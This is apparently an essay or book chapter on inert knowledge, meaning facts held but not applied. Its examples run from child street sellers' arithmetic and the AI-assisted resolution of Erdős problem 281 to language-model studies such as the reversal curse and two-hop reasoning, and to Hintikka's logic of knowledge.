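Hints didn't help the children, which counts against this explanation. If they knew the right method but were using the wrong one, telling them to think of a sum in a familiar, concrete setting should have improved their results. When Banerjee and colleagues tried this, the share of right answers fell by 2 percentage points, which could be chance. A hint to round the numbers raised it by 1 point. Stress doesn't seem to have hidden the children's ability either, since encouraging them lowered the stress they reported but didn't raise their scores.

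Perhaps the sellers lacked the skill of inventing a sale to match a given subtraction. The format explanation still fits them best, but it can't mean that a reminder alone would have let them use the full ability they had at the stall. Philosophers might describe them in terms of fragmentation, the view that a mind's information is divided into parts, each available for some purposes but not others.

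### What the hints reveal about each group

On the four tests, the sellers do much as one would expect of people with action-guiding knowledge. They easily solve new problems that resemble familiar ones, such as a sale at a new price, but a hint helps little when the setting is different. They can state part of what they know. When the researchers in Delhi asked how they had priced goods from their own stall, 44% of the explanations involved rounding or splitting up numbers, as when someone finds 11 × 43 by adding 43 to 10 × 43. The sellers therefore often know the steps explicitly, but probably not the law that justifies them.

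Neither study tested recognition directly. A fair test would show the sellers 70 and 120 as answers to 40 × 3, and then as prices for three coconuts at 40 each. If they hesitated over the multiplication problem but not the price, they would know how to check the answer but not be applying that knowledge to the problem.

The results with hints suggest a different explanation for the schoolchildren's errors: their knowledge of how to calculate without paper was missing rather than inert. Those who got Vishal's shopping wrong tried again, some after being told to break the problem into parts and round the numbers. The children given these hints did no better than those who simply tried again. Even with both hints, only 5% of the schoolchildren had solved the problem by then, compared with 50% of the working children. Judging by what pupils of about the same age could do on paper, the schoolchildren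 almost certainly knew the arithmetic, but they had no quick method for doing it in their heads.

The pupils who answered "31 remainder 12" probably come closest to having the whole solution. They had done the division, which was the hard part, and left out only what any child knows, that the last 12 soldiers need a bus too. Asking where those soldiers would sit would give too much away, but asking "how many buses should the army order?" adds no mathematics and would probably be enough to lead most of these pupils to the right answer.

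## Erdős problem 281: an answer that followed from known theorems

Professional mathematicians also miss answers that follow from what they know. In 1980 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham published a question about remainders that was considered open for the next 45 years. In January 2026 a contributor to an online forum noticed that two old theorems answer it. Erdős himself had proved one of them with Harold Davenport in 1936.

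### The question

A congruence class is the set of whole numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number, the modulus. The class 1 mod 4, for example, consists of 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Its density, the share of whole numbers that belong to it in the long run, is 1/4. Several classes together cover the numbers in a repeating pattern, so their density is the proportion they cover within one period (Cambie 2025, *Proving it is impossible; on Erdős problem #278*).

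With the moduli 4 and 6, the pattern repeats every 12 numbers. The classes 0 mod 4 and 0 mod 6 cover 0, 4, 6 and 8, which is 4 of the 12, or 1/3. If 1 mod 6 replaces 0 mod 6, the classes no longer overlap at 0, so they cover five numbers (0, 1, 4, 7 and 8), or 5/12.

In *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory*, Erdős and Graham (1980) asked the following question. Suppose an infinite list of moduli n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … has the property that, whichever congruence class one picks for each modulus, the integers in none of the chosen classes have density 0. For every ε > 0, is there a k such that, whichever classes one picks, the integers in none of the first k classes have density less than ε?

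The answer is not yes simply because the whole list covers nearly everything, since an infinite list of classes can do that even when no finite part of it comes close. For example, the classes 1 mod 4, 2 mod 16, 3 mod 64 and so on together cover every positive whole number, because the number m belongs to the mth class. But the first k classes never cover more than 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the numbers, so at least 2/3 remain uncovered however large k is.

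This isn't a counterexample to what Erdős and Graham asked, because choosing the class 0 for each of the same moduli covers only the multiples of 4. But the example does show that a proof has to use the assumption about every choice of classes.

### The short proof

The first of the two theorems is by C. A. Rogers. Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, states that for a given finite list of moduli, no choice of classes covers less than the zero classes do. The uncovered density is therefore greatest when every class is zero. For example, with the moduli 2 and 4, the zero classes leave 1/2 of the numbers uncovered, because every multiple of 4 is already a multiple of 2. The classes 0 mod 2 and 1 mod 4 don't overlap, so they leave only 1/4 uncovered.

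The theorem has a fairly short proof, which starts with the case where all the moduli are powers of one prime. If the moduli are 2, 4 and 8, for example, the zero classes cover only the even numbers. Any other choice of classes still includes a whole class mod 2, so it covers at least as much.

Other moduli can be handled one prime at a time. Knowing a number's remainder mod 12, for instance, amounts to knowing its remainders mod 4 and mod 3. Among the numbers with a particular remainder mod 3, each chosen class either has no members or looks like a class modulo a power of 2. By the first case, setting all the power-of-2 remainders to zero can't increase the coverage among these numbers, and the same is true for every other remainder mod 3. The same step then works for the prime 3, and in general for each prime in turn, until every class has remainder zero.

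So it is enough to answer the question for zero classes, which cover exactly the multiples of n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on. By assumption, almost every number is a multiple of at least one of these. The remaining step is to show that the multiples of n₁, …, nₖ together have density close to 1 when k is large.

This is where the 1936 theorem comes in. A set of multiples doesn't always have a density, because the share of numbers that belong to it can keep rising and falling. Davenport and Erdős (1936), in *On sequences of positive integers*, proved that it always has a logarithmic density, which counts each number n with weight 1/n, and that this equals the lower density, the level to which the ordinary share keeps falling back. They used Dirichlet series, which are sums with weights 1/nˢ, and weights of this kind also give what the problem needs:

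1. Pick a whole number n at random with probability proportional to 1/nˢ, where s is slightly more than 1.
2. The chance that n is a multiple of 2 is 1/2ˢ, a little less than 1/2, and similarly for other numbers. As s falls towards 1, n becomes more likely to contain high powers of each prime, and so more likely to be a multiple of one of the first k moduli.
3. In the limit, this chance equals the density of those multiples, Dₖ. For every s above 1, it is therefore at most Dₖ.
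4. So the chance that n is a multiple of any modulus on the infinite list is at most the limit of Dₖ as k grows.
5. But almost every whole number is such a multiple, so this chance approaches 1 as s approaches 1. The limit of Dₖ must be 1.

Therefore, for some k, the zero classes leave less than ε uncovered. By Rogers's theorem, every other choice of classes for the same k moduli leaves no more uncovered than the zero classes do, so the answer to the problem is yes.

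### The events of January 2026

This problem is number 281 on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's problems. According to Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, Neel Somani gave it to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro on 17 January 2026. The model produced a proof that doesn't use Rogers's theorem.

Rogers moves every class to zero, whereas this proof shifts them all by the same random amount. Suppose the answer were no. A standard argument then gives one infinite choice of classes that leaves at least ε uncovered at every finite stage. As the example with 4, 16 and 64 shows, the classes together might still cover everything. The proof therefore uses a larger system, in which a "number" can be any consistent set of remainders. Sizes in this system, unlike densities, carry over from the finite stages to the whole infinite choice, so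 the classes together leave a set of size at least ε uncovered. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, a result about long-run averages, then implies that after a random shift the classes almost certainly leave ordinary whole numbers of density at least ε uncovered. But the shifted classes are another choice of classes, so this contradicts the problem's assumption that every choice leaves density 0.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked the proof by translating it into more elementary terms. He was most impressed that the model had avoided mistakes about the order of limits, where the tempting argument goes wrong. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* that he called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem. In a database that the article cites, only 1% to 2% of such attempts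 had succeeded at the time.

Then a forum user, KoishiChan, pointed out that Rogers's theorem reduces the problem to the 1936 result. Tao moved the problem to the part of his list for problems with an earlier solution, but noted that the new proof was "rather different" from the old one. He also asked Gérald Tenenbaum, an expert on sets of multiples, who agreed that the two theorems immediately solve the problem. Tenenbaum wondered if the wording of the problem had changed, though according to Okonkwo no other version is known.

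### What Erdős knew

According to Bloom's page for the problem, Erdős must have been familiar with both results. If so, this is a case of inert knowledge, because he published the question as open even though combining the two theorems takes only a few lines. A hint to try Rogers's theorem would probably have been enough for him to find the answer, but he died in 1996, so nobody can test this.

Other cases make this less surprising. Problem 26 on Bloom's site also asks about sets of multiples, and Erdős posed it more than 40 years after he and Davenport published a theorem, in 1951, that immediately answers it.

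Tao gives a different account in *Rogers' theorem on sieving*, a blog post of 19 January 2026. He writes that Erdős was apparently unaware of Rogers's theorem, which had appeared in print only on three pages of *Sequences*, a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. Halberstam and Roth call the theorem unpublished in a footnote and say that Rogers had told them of it. Tao found only three later papers that cite it. One is *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* (2007), by Michael Filaseta and four other experts, who learned of the theorem from Tenenbaum only after writing their paper.

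On this account, the case is only partly one of unused knowledge. Erdős had the theorem that settles the zero classes, but he lacked Rogers's theorem, which reduces every other choice to them. That theorem followed from arithmetic he knew, but he couldn't have taken it for granted, because it isn't true of shifted sets in general. Kucheriaviy shows that the corresponding statement fails in some other number systems, even with only three sets.

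The evidence favours Tao. According to Cambie, Erdős and Graham asked in the same 1980 book whether the worst choice of classes is to make all the remainders equal. Rogers had already proved this, since equal remainders give the same pattern as zero remainders, shifted along the number line. Erdős and Graham would probably not have asked the question if either had had the theorem in mind.

Erdős may still have seen Rogers's theorem. Halberstam and Roth used it mainly to simplify the proof of another of Erdős's theorems, so he had some reason to read those pages. In a forum comment, Tao suggested more cautiously that Erdős may not have recalled the theorem when he and Graham prepared their survey. In that case, Erdős would have been more like Sam, who had forgotten the extra red ball, than like someone who had never heard of the theorem.

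The question about equal remainders also shows that Erdős and Graham had more of the solution than Tao's account suggests. They had already thought of the statement they needed, although they didn't know it was true. By the 1936 theorem, if equal remainders are the worst choice, the answer to problem 281 is yes. Even if neither of them had ever heard of Rogers, they knew enough to present problem 281 as a consequence of the statement about equal remainders, but they seem not to have noticed the connection.

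Tao has suggested why they might have missed it. The problem doesn't need the theory of covering congruences, but it looks as if it does, and both men were experts in that theory. They may therefore have thought the problem was harder than it was. If he is right, their expertise worked a little like a lure, except that it suggested a method rather than a wrong answer.

### Solutions that a field does not know it has

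Whatever Erdős knew in 1980, other mathematicians had everything they needed by 1986, when R. J. Simpson independently proved a result equivalent to Rogers's. The supposedly missing theorem was also on Bloom's site, under Simpson's name, three entries before the problem it solved. A January 2026 copy of *Problem #278*, the site's page on the question about equal remainders, credits Simpson with the answer and gives his formula for the least possible coverage, which for the moduli 4 and 6 is 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/3.

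The information scientist Don Swanson called this situation "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. In his best-known example, some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, who get attacks of cold, white fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Both findings were public, but nobody had combined them to suggest that fish oil might help. Problem 281 is similar, except that the results to be combined were two theorems.

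Mathematicians sometimes overlook a complete solution that has already been published. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open. In practice, "open" there means roughly that a professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a larger search in January 2026, in which a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the open problems. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

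One reason is that people have little cause to remember these solutions. Scientific American notes that a solution to an obscure Erdős problem is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and that later papers rarely cite it. Some solutions don't mention Erdős at all. Gemini found a solution to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose author didn't know that it answered one of Erdős's questions. Bloom's readers knew the question, but it seems that nobody who knew it also knew of the remark until 2026.

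Mathematicians who asked about problem 1089 were told it was open, so it is a stretch to say that the field explicitly knew the answer. The field had the answer only in the weaker sense that anyone could have found it by reading the right paper, and few people will spend much time reading for a minor problem.

The hint test also works, loosely, for a community. Other mathematicians learned from Somani's post that problem 281 had a solution. The post didn't mention Rogers, but KoishiChan soon found the older solution. Something similar had happened a few weeks earlier. According to Quanta Magazine, Kevin Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025. He and Liam Price believed it was the first time a language model working alone had solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

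These hints did more than a bare hint does for one person, because they also attracted readers who might never have looked at the problem. Still, the answer to problem 333 was in print, and people found it within a few hours once they had a reason to look. This had happened to Barreto once before, and he asked the site's members to search the literature harder before calling a problem open.

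## Language models that state a rule and fail to use it

GPT-5.2 Pro proved the answer to an Erdős problem, but language models also fail at much easier tasks even when they can state every fact they need. Researchers can train a model on made-up facts and then check that it can repeat them, which is an advantage over experiments on people because nobody knows exactly what a young coconut seller or a Princeton student has learned.

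### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word (a "token") at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the words that actually come next in the training texts more probable. If many of the texts mention that Plato taught Aristotle, training makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught". The weights don't contain a sentence about Plato that the model could look up.

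A model can also draw on facts in its prompt, which includes the user's question, any documents that come with it, and whatever the model has already written in reply. Having a fact in the prompt instead of the weights is a little like having the fortress story on the desk instead of in memory, but the difference can matter much more for models.

This is one reason models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering. Once a model writes down an intermediate result, that result is in the text for the model to use in the next step. Several of the experiments below forbid written reasoning to test what a model can do with its weights alone.

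### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the language model GPT-3 further training (fine-tuning) on facts about invented celebrities, each worded in 30 ways. One group of sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked about the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when asked about the name.

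When other training sentences put the name first, the model could often describe the person but never produced the name from the description. The right name was no more probable than a random one. Adding training examples that stated other facts in both orders didn't help.

The reversed fact follows from the original in one step, since if A is B, then B is A. Models can take this step when the original sentence is in the prompt. They failed only when they had to recall that sentence from training.

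Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name her son. Older models showed the same gap, though they lacked the training that may have made GPT-4 avoid discussing private individuals.

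The reversal curse probably comes from a common way of training language models, which makes later words more probable after earlier ones but not the reverse. Models trained in other ways largely avoid it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on a reversal test, while GLM, which learns partly by filling gaps in a text, scored about 80%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also reports much better results from training models on texts in both directions.

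People have a mild version of the same problem. For example, they find it harder to say the alphabet backwards than forwards. But someone who had read 30 times that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" could surely name its composer some of the time.

### Codebooks and mazes

The models in those tests are now old, but Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained new ones from scratch and found the same failure. They connect it with experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food in a maze but ran straight to it when they were hungry later. The rats had learned where the food was before they had any use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly can't learn this way.

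In the clearest experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a model learned many codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training texts listed a codebook's replacements, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, the researchers left a few symbols out of every message, so the training texts listed the replacements for those symbols but never used them.

After training, the model could recite these codebooks correctly, and it could encode the missing symbols if the codebook was in the prompt. But when it had to encode them from memory, it got almost none right. This is a very clear case of inert knowledge, because separate tests showed that the model could both state the rule and apply it.

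Putting the relevant training text back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant texts, solved the problem almost completely. However, Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant text themselves, which gave the model more help than Gick and Holyoak's hint gave the students, who had to remember the stories. Problem 281 would also have been much easier for a mathematician with the right three pages of *Sequences* open.

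Even this help depended on earlier practice. When the training texts for the reversal task never included a fact and its reversal side by side, the model reversed only about 12% of new facts, although the right text was in the prompt. When a model had to navigate a maze to an object that had never been its goal, the retrieved texts improved its results, but it still did much worse than with familiar goals.

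Some failures are hard to detect because a model can reach the right answer by association instead of applying the rule. A model that has learned that most birds have wings may correctly answer that eagles do, even though this was never stated in its training text, because "eagle" appears in similar contexts to the names of other birds. When Lampinen and colleagues removed such clues from the test, performance fell.

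### Combining two facts without writing

Suppose a model has learned from one text that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Researchers call "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question, because answering it takes two steps, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues then asked the models the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

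All four models could recall the individual facts. They answered most of the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't.

One possible reason is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. A model processes its prompt layer by layer, so to answer without writing out the steps, it has to retrieve "Hay" in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored only in an earlier layer, the model has already passed that layer when it needs the fact. But the order should be right about half the time by chance, so this can't explain a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into the late ones, and the models still failed. They now suspect that the model represents "Hay" in one form when it is an answer and in another when it is the start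 of a new question.

Language models can sometimes combine two facts without writing out the steps. Llama answered some questions correctly this way when both facts appeared in the same training text or in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20% of the time when only one fact was invented and it had to know the other from its original training. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say who created that language. It knew only about 65% of the facts it needed from its original training.

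Newer models do considerably better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to combine real facts that they could already recall, again without written reasoning. In one question, they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Hardly anyone can have written about Tesla's age and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

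| Origin of the two facts | Model | Right answers without writing |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate texts (Balesni and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and two others | Chance level |
| One invented, one real (Balesni and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |
| Both real (Redwood Research) | Claude Opus 4 | 31% |
| Both real (Redwood Research) | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |

The questions differ from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the improvement is due to better models. But Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the same questions, and their scores fell to 7% and 34%, respectively, when a question needed three facts. A newer version doesn't always do better, because Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

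Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text. The models had to follow one link in the prompt and then retrieve a year of birth, which the paper considers perhaps the simplest possible two-hop question. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only the largest models of the standard type did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

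The best current models do far better than this. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that they can reliably track data through five or six steps without writing anything down. That mainly tests whether a model can follow links, and a model that passes may still fail to recall and combine two facts from its training.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Knowing a concept should involve more than repeating its definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. In game theory, a strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player a better result than any other, whatever the opponents do. After defining this, a model might have to construct a game in which one player has such a strategy.

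The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still made many mistakes:

- They wrongly judged whether something was an example of the concept in about 27% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. (Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.)
- When they had to produce an example of their own, 40% were wrong.
- When they had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, 40% of the answers were wrong.

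In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the sham villages of legend. They argue that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will also define it wrongly, so a correct definition is good evidence of understanding. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, a correct definition from a model is much weaker evidence.

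The argument is optimistic in assuming that people who can state a rule can also use it. Whitehead complained that a class can recite things it can't use, and the woman who took 57 for a prime could have stated the digit rule perfectly. Mancoridis and colleagues accept something like this for the quadratic formula, since nobody would credit a student with understanding it until she had applied it a few times. They therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter standard, under which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. The models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. This is a better argument than the one about definitions, although no people took the same tests for comparison.

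Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had produced. The answers often conflicted, and the researchers conclude that the models' ideas of the concepts are incoherent. That conclusion fits GPT-4o, which contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but it fits DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, rather poorly. R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but misapplied the concepts about as often as the others, which is much closer to how people misunderstand things.

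All seven models were released before mid-2025, so these percentages no longer describe the best models.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There is a simple rule for any number of disks n:

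1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, by the same rule.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other n − 1 disks on top of it, again by the same rule.

The number of moves for n disks, T(n), satisfies T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. This gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning on this and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks but failed nearly every time with about 8 or more. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same number of disks. This seems a stronger failure than any of those above, because the model had the rule in its prompt and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

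Critics replied that the test measured the wrong thing. The full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, and listing them would exceed the token limit even at three tokens a move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always succeeded in writing a short program that prints that solution.

Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the cases with more than 12 disks, but they point out that the models failed long before they ran out of space for their output. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also object that the program is a standard exercise and probably appears in the training texts. If so, writing it shows only what was already accepted, that the model can state the rule.

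The failure may still be just an accumulation of occasional errors. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets m moves right with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.99, it would solve 5 disks 73% of the time, 8 disks 8% of the time, and 10 disks almost never, so it would look as if it had suddenly lost the ability to reason. Supplying the rule wouldn't help, because the model already had the rule and made its errors in carrying it out.

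Two findings don't fit this explanation very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If it slipped at a constant rate, its first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The models also wrote less reasoning when the puzzles got too hard for them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions the possibility that they somehow registered that they couldn't finish and made less effort. People might well make less effort too if they were told to write down 1,023 moves.

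Some of the other items in the original experiments were unfair because they had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* notes. These were versions of the river-crossing puzzle, in which several pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues accept that six or more pairs need a boat for four instead of three, and now leave those cases out. They reply that most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. This answers the objection. It also suggests that length alone doesn't explain the failures, since the same models could list 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

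### From muddy children to gymnasts

One way to study the effect of familiarity is to start with a famous puzzle and change it a little at a time. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) does this with the muddy children puzzle. Ten children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether they know if their own is muddy.

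If only one child is muddy, she sees nine clean faces and knows at once that she is the muddy one. If nobody knows in the first round, there must be at least two muddy children, so anyone who sees exactly one muddy face knows in the second round that she is muddy too. In general, k muddy children all find out in round k. Someone who remembers this rule can answer by counting faces and rounds, without thinking through what each child knows.

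Gabay and colleagues used three versions of the puzzle, starting with the familiar one. The second replaced the children with gymnasts who knew whether the others had reached an Olympic final but not whether they themselves had. To make it more confusing, the researchers sometimes had the model answer as a celebrity in an unlikely position, such as the singer Lizzo having qualified. In the third version, each gymnast knew only some of the others' results, as set out in a grid of zeros and ones.

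| Version | Right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning that relied on a known puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts who see only some results | 66.8% | 15% |

The last column is based on 100 samples of the model's written reasoning for each version. On the first two versions, Gemini often identified the puzzle as a variant of a classic and applied the known solution. On the third, it mostly stopped doing so and used the terms of formal logic, but it made many more mistakes. The other models in the main comparison also did worse on the third version.

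Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by mapping a new problem onto a familiar one and struggle when they have to work out who knows what. They rightly don't regard the mapping as cheating, since people solve problems this way too. A model that maps a story about gymnasts onto the muddy children puzzle does what most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do with the fortress and the tumour. But the gymnast story keeps the puzzle's announcement, rounds and most of its wording, so the likeness is much easier to spot.

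The inference from the third version is less secure because it depends on all three versions being equally hard to work out from scratch. Gabay and colleagues assume this when they say the logic stays the same. But once the gymnasts see different things, counting is no longer enough, and a solver has to check the grid for what each of the other nine could have concluded. Most people would find this harder too. The drop therefore shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the harder reasoning, but the model might still have been able to solve the easier versions without recognising them.

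### Applying the four tests to models

Language models pass the first test, stating the needed facts, so easily that the test has little value. Many texts define a haiku or explain the Tower of Hanoi, and a model can repeat the definition or explanation without having used it. People can also recite facts by rote, but rarely on so many subjects.

An instruction to reason step by step is the natural choice for a bare hint, because it adds no facts. It took the models that Balesni and colleagues tested from chance level to mostly right answers, so by this test they had the knowledge and weren't using it. However, a hint usually redirects a person's attention, while this one gives the model room to do a calculation that it couldn't otherwise do. It is closer to giving the Delhi schoolchildren pen and paper than to telling a student that an earlier story might help.

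Some hints that help models would make no sense for people. In *Think Fast*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% on causal reasoning when it answered without writing out its reasoning, and repeating the question 50 times in the prompt raised the score by 20 percentage points. The same repetition lowered the older Opus 4.1's score by about 8 points.

Recognition is harder to define for a model. Berglund and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the right name and found no sign that it favoured that name. This was still a test of recall, because the name wasn't in the prompt. Asking "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose 'Abyssal Melodies'?" would be a fairer test of recognition, because a model that had learned the fact with the name first could recall it in the order it learned it. GPT-4o's remark that its own word didn't rhyme shows that a model can reject a wrong answer it has just given. Meyer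 and Frederick's participants were worse at this, since most of those who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong defended their answers.

Experiments on models are most useful for studying new instances, because researchers can control how new an instance is. The codebook model had encoded thousands of messages and failed only on symbols it had never had to encode. Researchers could not separate practised from unpractised sums so exactly for the sellers in Recife and Delhi.

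The comparison with people is weakest in experiments that forbid the model from writing out intermediate steps. Someone who has to find the birthplace of Russ's wife can say "Hay" to herself and continue from there. A model that can't write out its steps has only one pass through its layers for each token of its answer, so its failures are best compared with the first answers people gave under time pressure in the bat-and-ball experiments. The Tower of Hanoi and gymnast problems allow a fairer comparison because the models could write while solving them, but Shojaee and Gabay and their colleagues report no results for people on the same tasks.

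## Formal logics that separate implicit from explicit belief

Most of the people and models in these cases missed an answer that followed from what they already knew. This can't happen in the logic that philosophers and computer scientists usually use for knowledge, where anyone who knows the premises automatically knows the conclusion. Logicians have tried several repairs. The bat-and-ball puzzle is a good test of them because psychologists have learned so much about how people get it wrong.

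### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the standard account in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Someone indoors with the curtains drawn considers both rainy and dry worlds possible. When she looks out and sees rain, she rules out the dry ones. On this account, she knows whatever is true in all the worlds she hasn't ruled out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, write W′ for the set of worlds that an agent considers possible, and give the usual definition:

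Kφ is true if and only if φ is true in every world in W′.

Deductive closure follows in four steps:

1. Suppose she knows φ and also knows "if φ, then ψ".
2. By the definition, both are true in every world in W′.
3. In any world where φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both true, ψ is true as well.
4. So ψ is true in every world in W′, which means that she knows ψ.

She also knows every logical truth, however long, because logical truths hold in all worlds. And if φ entails ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is, so she can't know φ without knowing ψ. These two properties are called logical omniscience, and they hold regardless of how clever she is or how long she has thought about the matter.

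To apply the definition to the bat and the ball, let a world be a pair of prices in whole cents, each from 0 to 110. There are 111 × 111 = 12,321 pairs. The bat and ball cost $1.10 together in 111 of them. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball in 11 of the 12,321, from a free ball with a $1.00 bat to a 10-cent ball with a $1.10 bat. Only one pair meets both conditions, a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat. This is the only world left for someone who has taken in both conditions, so according to the model she knows that the ball costs 5 cents as soon as she has finished reading.

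This describes the information in the puzzle well, but only about a third of the people who read it give the right answer.

*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) explains that Hintikka first replied to this difficulty by saying that his rules are about what a person can defend. If she would accept an argument that leads from what she knows to a price of 5 cents, it would be irrational for her to keep saying that she doesn't know the price. Jago objects that the logic also covers arguments that are too long for anyone to follow, let alone accept. Hintikka could require only that a proof exists, whether or not she would accept it. But the reply would then be circular, since it would amount to saying that she knows whatever follows from what she knows because it follows.

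The reply also applies only once someone has heard the argument. At that point they have no excuse for insisting on 10 cents, but people write down 10 cents before they hear it.

As Jago points out, mathematicians surely learned something when they saw the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a good reason to reject another possible defense of the model, that deduction never provides new information because the conclusion is already contained in the premises. Hintikka had rejected that claim by 1975.

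### Someone who believes 10 cents

The same definition works for belief if W′ contains the worlds that fit what a person believes. Suppose she believes both sentences of the puzzle and also that the ball costs 10 cents. None of the 12,321 pairs fits all three beliefs, so W′ is empty. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds in W′, because there are none in which it could be false. So by this definition she believes that the ball costs 10 cents, that it costs 5 cents, and that it costs a million dollars.

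Logicians can avoid this result by requiring W′ to contain at least one world. Then nobody believes a contradiction, but the logic can no longer describe the person who answers 10 cents.

If she has misread the second sentence as saying that the bat costs $1.00, one world fits her beliefs, with a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat, and the model has no trouble with her. But misreading doesn't explain the people who claimed that their own prices of $100 and $10 differ by $100, and there is no world in which they do. (Hintikka's later solution was to admit impossible worlds, with contradictions too subtle for the agent to notice.)

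### Two kinds of belief

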